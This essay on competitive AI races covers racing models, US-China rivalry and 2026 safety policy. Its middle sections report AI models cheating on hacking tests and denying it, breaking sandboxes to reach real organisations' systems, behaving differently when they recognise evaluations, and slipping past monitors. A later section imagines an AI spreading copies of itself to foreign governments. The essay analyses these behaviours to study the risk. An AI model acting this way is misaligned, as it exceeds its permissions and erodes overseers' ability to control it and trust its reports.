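"Capability" in this model is a team's skill, so the bottom row means that a race is less dangerous when cutting corners gains little time, not that more powerful AI is safer. Rivalry therefore threatens slow precautions most, because a company that waits three months before using a new model gives up far more of its lead than one that adds a quick test.

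The model has one race and one winner, and every team knows how much risk it is taking. Real developers don't know their risk, and they may be too optimistic about it. On the other hand, some safety work makes a product better, so it doesn't always slow development. The model shows that rivals can end up with a danger none of them wanted, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

### How the stakes change with capability

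In this model, enmity is what a team loses if its rival succeeds, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Suppose that more capable AI makes a disaster twice as bad but defeat no worse. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the teams take more care. When everyone's capability is public, the risk of disaster falls from 67 percent to 42 percent. Expected harm still rises by a quarter because each disaster does twice the harm, but it would have doubled if the teams had not become more careful.

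Political rivalry can remove that extra care, because losing the race may become worse too. A company that loses gives up sales, but a government might expect to lose its independence to a rival with overwhelming AI. If defeat and disaster both become twice as bad, enmity stays at 1, so the teams cut as many corners as before and expected harm doubles. Whether capability and politics make each other's dangers worse therefore depends on what governments think they would lose by coming second.

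Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Some people fear this level of enmity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The warning includes a comparison to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

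### Three dangers in a race between states

Rendall and colleagues consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that a country that starts such a race may lose it, that the race may lead to war, and that people may lose control of whatever the winner builds.

The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win. Military AI also leaves less time to think in a crisis. A government that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might attack before the gap became permanent. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so an attack is hard to imagine. But the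 United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and most of the relevant chips come from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway.

A race could lead to loss of control by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a problem and for the two countries to share solutions. The least cautious developer gains the most influence, since only one has to go ahead with a dangerous system for control to be lost. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for two developers.

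It is less clear than speeches suggest that the United States and China are racing. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed the American company Nvidia to sell China some of its advanced chips, which would be surprising in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry, which benefits from it. A secret Chinese programme might not be visible from outside. But if they are right, believing in a race is itself dangerous, because China may decide to race if it thinks the United States already is.

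### The case for a lead

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same fears. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. In the model, when capabilities are public, a leader with a lead twice as large chooses twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

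That lead is hard to get because the gap may stay the same if both countries speed up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues add that China might not wait quietly while the United States finished, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that a government with a lead might not use it to improve safety.

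How useful a lead is depends on how long alignment takes. If six months of extra work would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long on its own. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks the world needs many years of slower development. No likely lead would last that long, so he wants an agreement with China. Amodei (2026) is more hopeful, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That criticism is fair, but Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement that nobody can yet check.

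A careful company might also lead its rivals to act more responsibly, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it assumes that safety only slows a team down. If safety also attracts good researchers, it raises the team's capability and weakens the incentive to cut corners. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. It would be more convincing if rivals had copied a practice that delayed them by months, since many companies will copy one that barely slows them down.

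Deterrence could instead work by making victory impossible. If each state expected the other to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, neither would gain much by rushing. Rendall and colleagues cite disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop such a project. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres might stop it more reliably, but could start a war. Each state would also need to know how far its rival had got, which gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. Deterrence may therefore reduce the danger of losing control of AI only by increasing the danger of war.

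### Unsafe behaviour in recent models

If capability made models more dangerous to their own developers, we would expect stronger models to break rules more often. In mid-2026 there was some evidence that they did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether five frontier models would cheat on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

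Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a later, more serious case. In this test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

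Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had accidentally given it access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as severe. This suggests such behaviour is rare overall, although the British result shows it can be common in a particular kind of test.

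The trend then changed. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

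Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. METR (2026) tested it before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks where success is easy to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Capability therefore rose while unsafe behaviour on this test fell by more than 90%. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that stronger models necessarily behave worse. Developers can apparently change how often a model breaks rules without making it weaker.

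A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. The rate fell to about a thirteenth of what it was, so if models had thirteen times as many opportunities to break out, there would be about as many incidents as before. Companies are likely to give better models more work and more access. Each incident could also do more harm, because a stronger model can do more once it has broken out.

### Better scores with weaker assurance

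Anthropic's risk rating did not improve as much as this score. In September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Two months later, the company still rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2. A score records what a model did in a test, but confidence in its safety also depends on whether it would act the same way elsewhere and whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

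Models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. The tools linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

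For example, suppose a model breaks out in 31 of 1,000 scenarios. If it can't tell tests from real work, we should expect a rate of about 3.1 percent in similar real situations. But if it recognises 900 of the scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, then all 31 breakouts happened in the other 100, and its rate in real work could be 31 percent.

Test awareness could also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The testers in Anthropic's four incidents had told Claude it was in a simulation. As cheema points out, Anthropic has published little about whether test awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of that effect is more useful to know than the 43 percent figure, and developers could try to measure it by making some tests much more realistic than others.

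Monitoring is the other source of assurance. Developers often have a second AI watch a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting, so that they can stop it in time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for UK AISI in December 2026 (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*) that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. Models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at following instructions to control what their written reasoning reveals. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. UK AISI concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

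This supports the capability half of the claim more strongly than the sandbox test counts against it, because the abilities that make models useful also seem to make them harder to monitor. In an invented example that combines the two findings, monitors miss 5 percent of Mythos 5's break-outs and 50 percent of Mythos 5.2's. In 1,000 scenarios like those in the test, about 20 of the older model's 390 break-outs would go unnoticed, compared with about 16 of the newer model's 31. The number of unnoticed break-outs, which matters most, would fall by only about a fifth. The real miss rates may be much lower, in which case the improvement would be worth more.

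Even checking old records is difficult. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records but missed a group of tests that had internet access. One of those tests led to a break-in in January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

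Rivalry makes these problems harder to fix. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its most dangerous tests. It resumed most of its work about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A public body with no competitor can stop for two months more easily than a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. A developer could also refuse to sell a model whose reasoning people can't read, but it would lose customers if a rival sold one that worked better.

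### Models that seek power

In all these incidents, the model went too far in carrying out a task people had given it. A model could also seek power more persistently. Besides the general argument that power helps with almost any goal, Rendall and colleagues give two political reasons why this might happen.

The governments that pay for the strongest AI systems will probably want them to increase national power. Training a model to gain an advantage over a rival state rewards it for gaining power, even if nobody wants the model to hold power itself. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in other areas, but researchers haven't shown that training for national advantage has this effect.

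Second, competition favours systems that gather power. If one state restrains its AI and another doesn't, the second may take influence from the first, and its methods will spread. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its own government asked.

Rivalry would also make foreign governments more likely to shelter a disobedient model. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Officials in a friendly state might report such an offer, but a government in an intense rivalry might be tempted to accept it. This is speculation about a system much more capable than today's, but the political part is plausible, since governments have often sheltered people who offered them a rival's secrets.

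The evidence for such models is still thin. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking was a large existential risk or that it was no such risk. The incidents of 2026 add some evidence, because models gained access to other people's computers, a form of power, as a means to an end, much as the theory predicts. But they were working on an assigned hacking task at the time. It would be much stronger evidence if a model kept its access afterwards or used it for a purpose of its own.

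### What companies did in 2026

The proposals to slow AI down provide a rare test of how rivals behave. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. If these companies regarded a rival's success as the worst possible outcome, they would have little reason to support a slowdown, although they give up nothing by supporting one until someone has to stop.

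Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait.

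Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go mainly to security and alignment. The delay shows that the company was able to risk falling behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it gave up part of its lead for safety.

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, and so most of its progress, continues during the six weeks. A 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying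 to every improvement in a model, would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a rule about how companies use their models could delay AI progress far more than postponing one training run.

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland wants a pause followed by negotiations with China, but if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing. Both men would therefore accept more danger because of a political rival. This is direct evidence for the first step of the argument, although neither has tried to estimate how much more danger he would accept.

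OpenAI proposed a different rule on the day Amodei's essay came out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The choice of measure matters as much as the promise to keep to a limit, because a limit that a company can game would do little to reassure its rivals.

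David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The worry is reasonable, because a rich company can easily pay for audits and resident evaluators that a new competitor may struggle to afford. The Pentagon dispute gives Anthropic another reason to want rules that bind every supplier. But the waiting period would mainly hold back the company with the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic. A law that applied only to the largest developers would address much of Sacks's objection.

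Congress could impose such a law on American companies, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. That is the main reason political rivalry is harder to manage than commercial rivalry. There has been some cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets each side warn the other after something has gone wrong, but an agreement to go slowly would require each side to check that the other was complying.

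Checking can also increase risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more chances when they learn how capable they and their rivals are, so a country that learned from published scores that it was just behind could start cutting corners. Secrecy isn't a good answer, as they acknowledge, because it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Evaluators inside companies could avoid part of the problem by confirming that a developer had kept its promises without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough.
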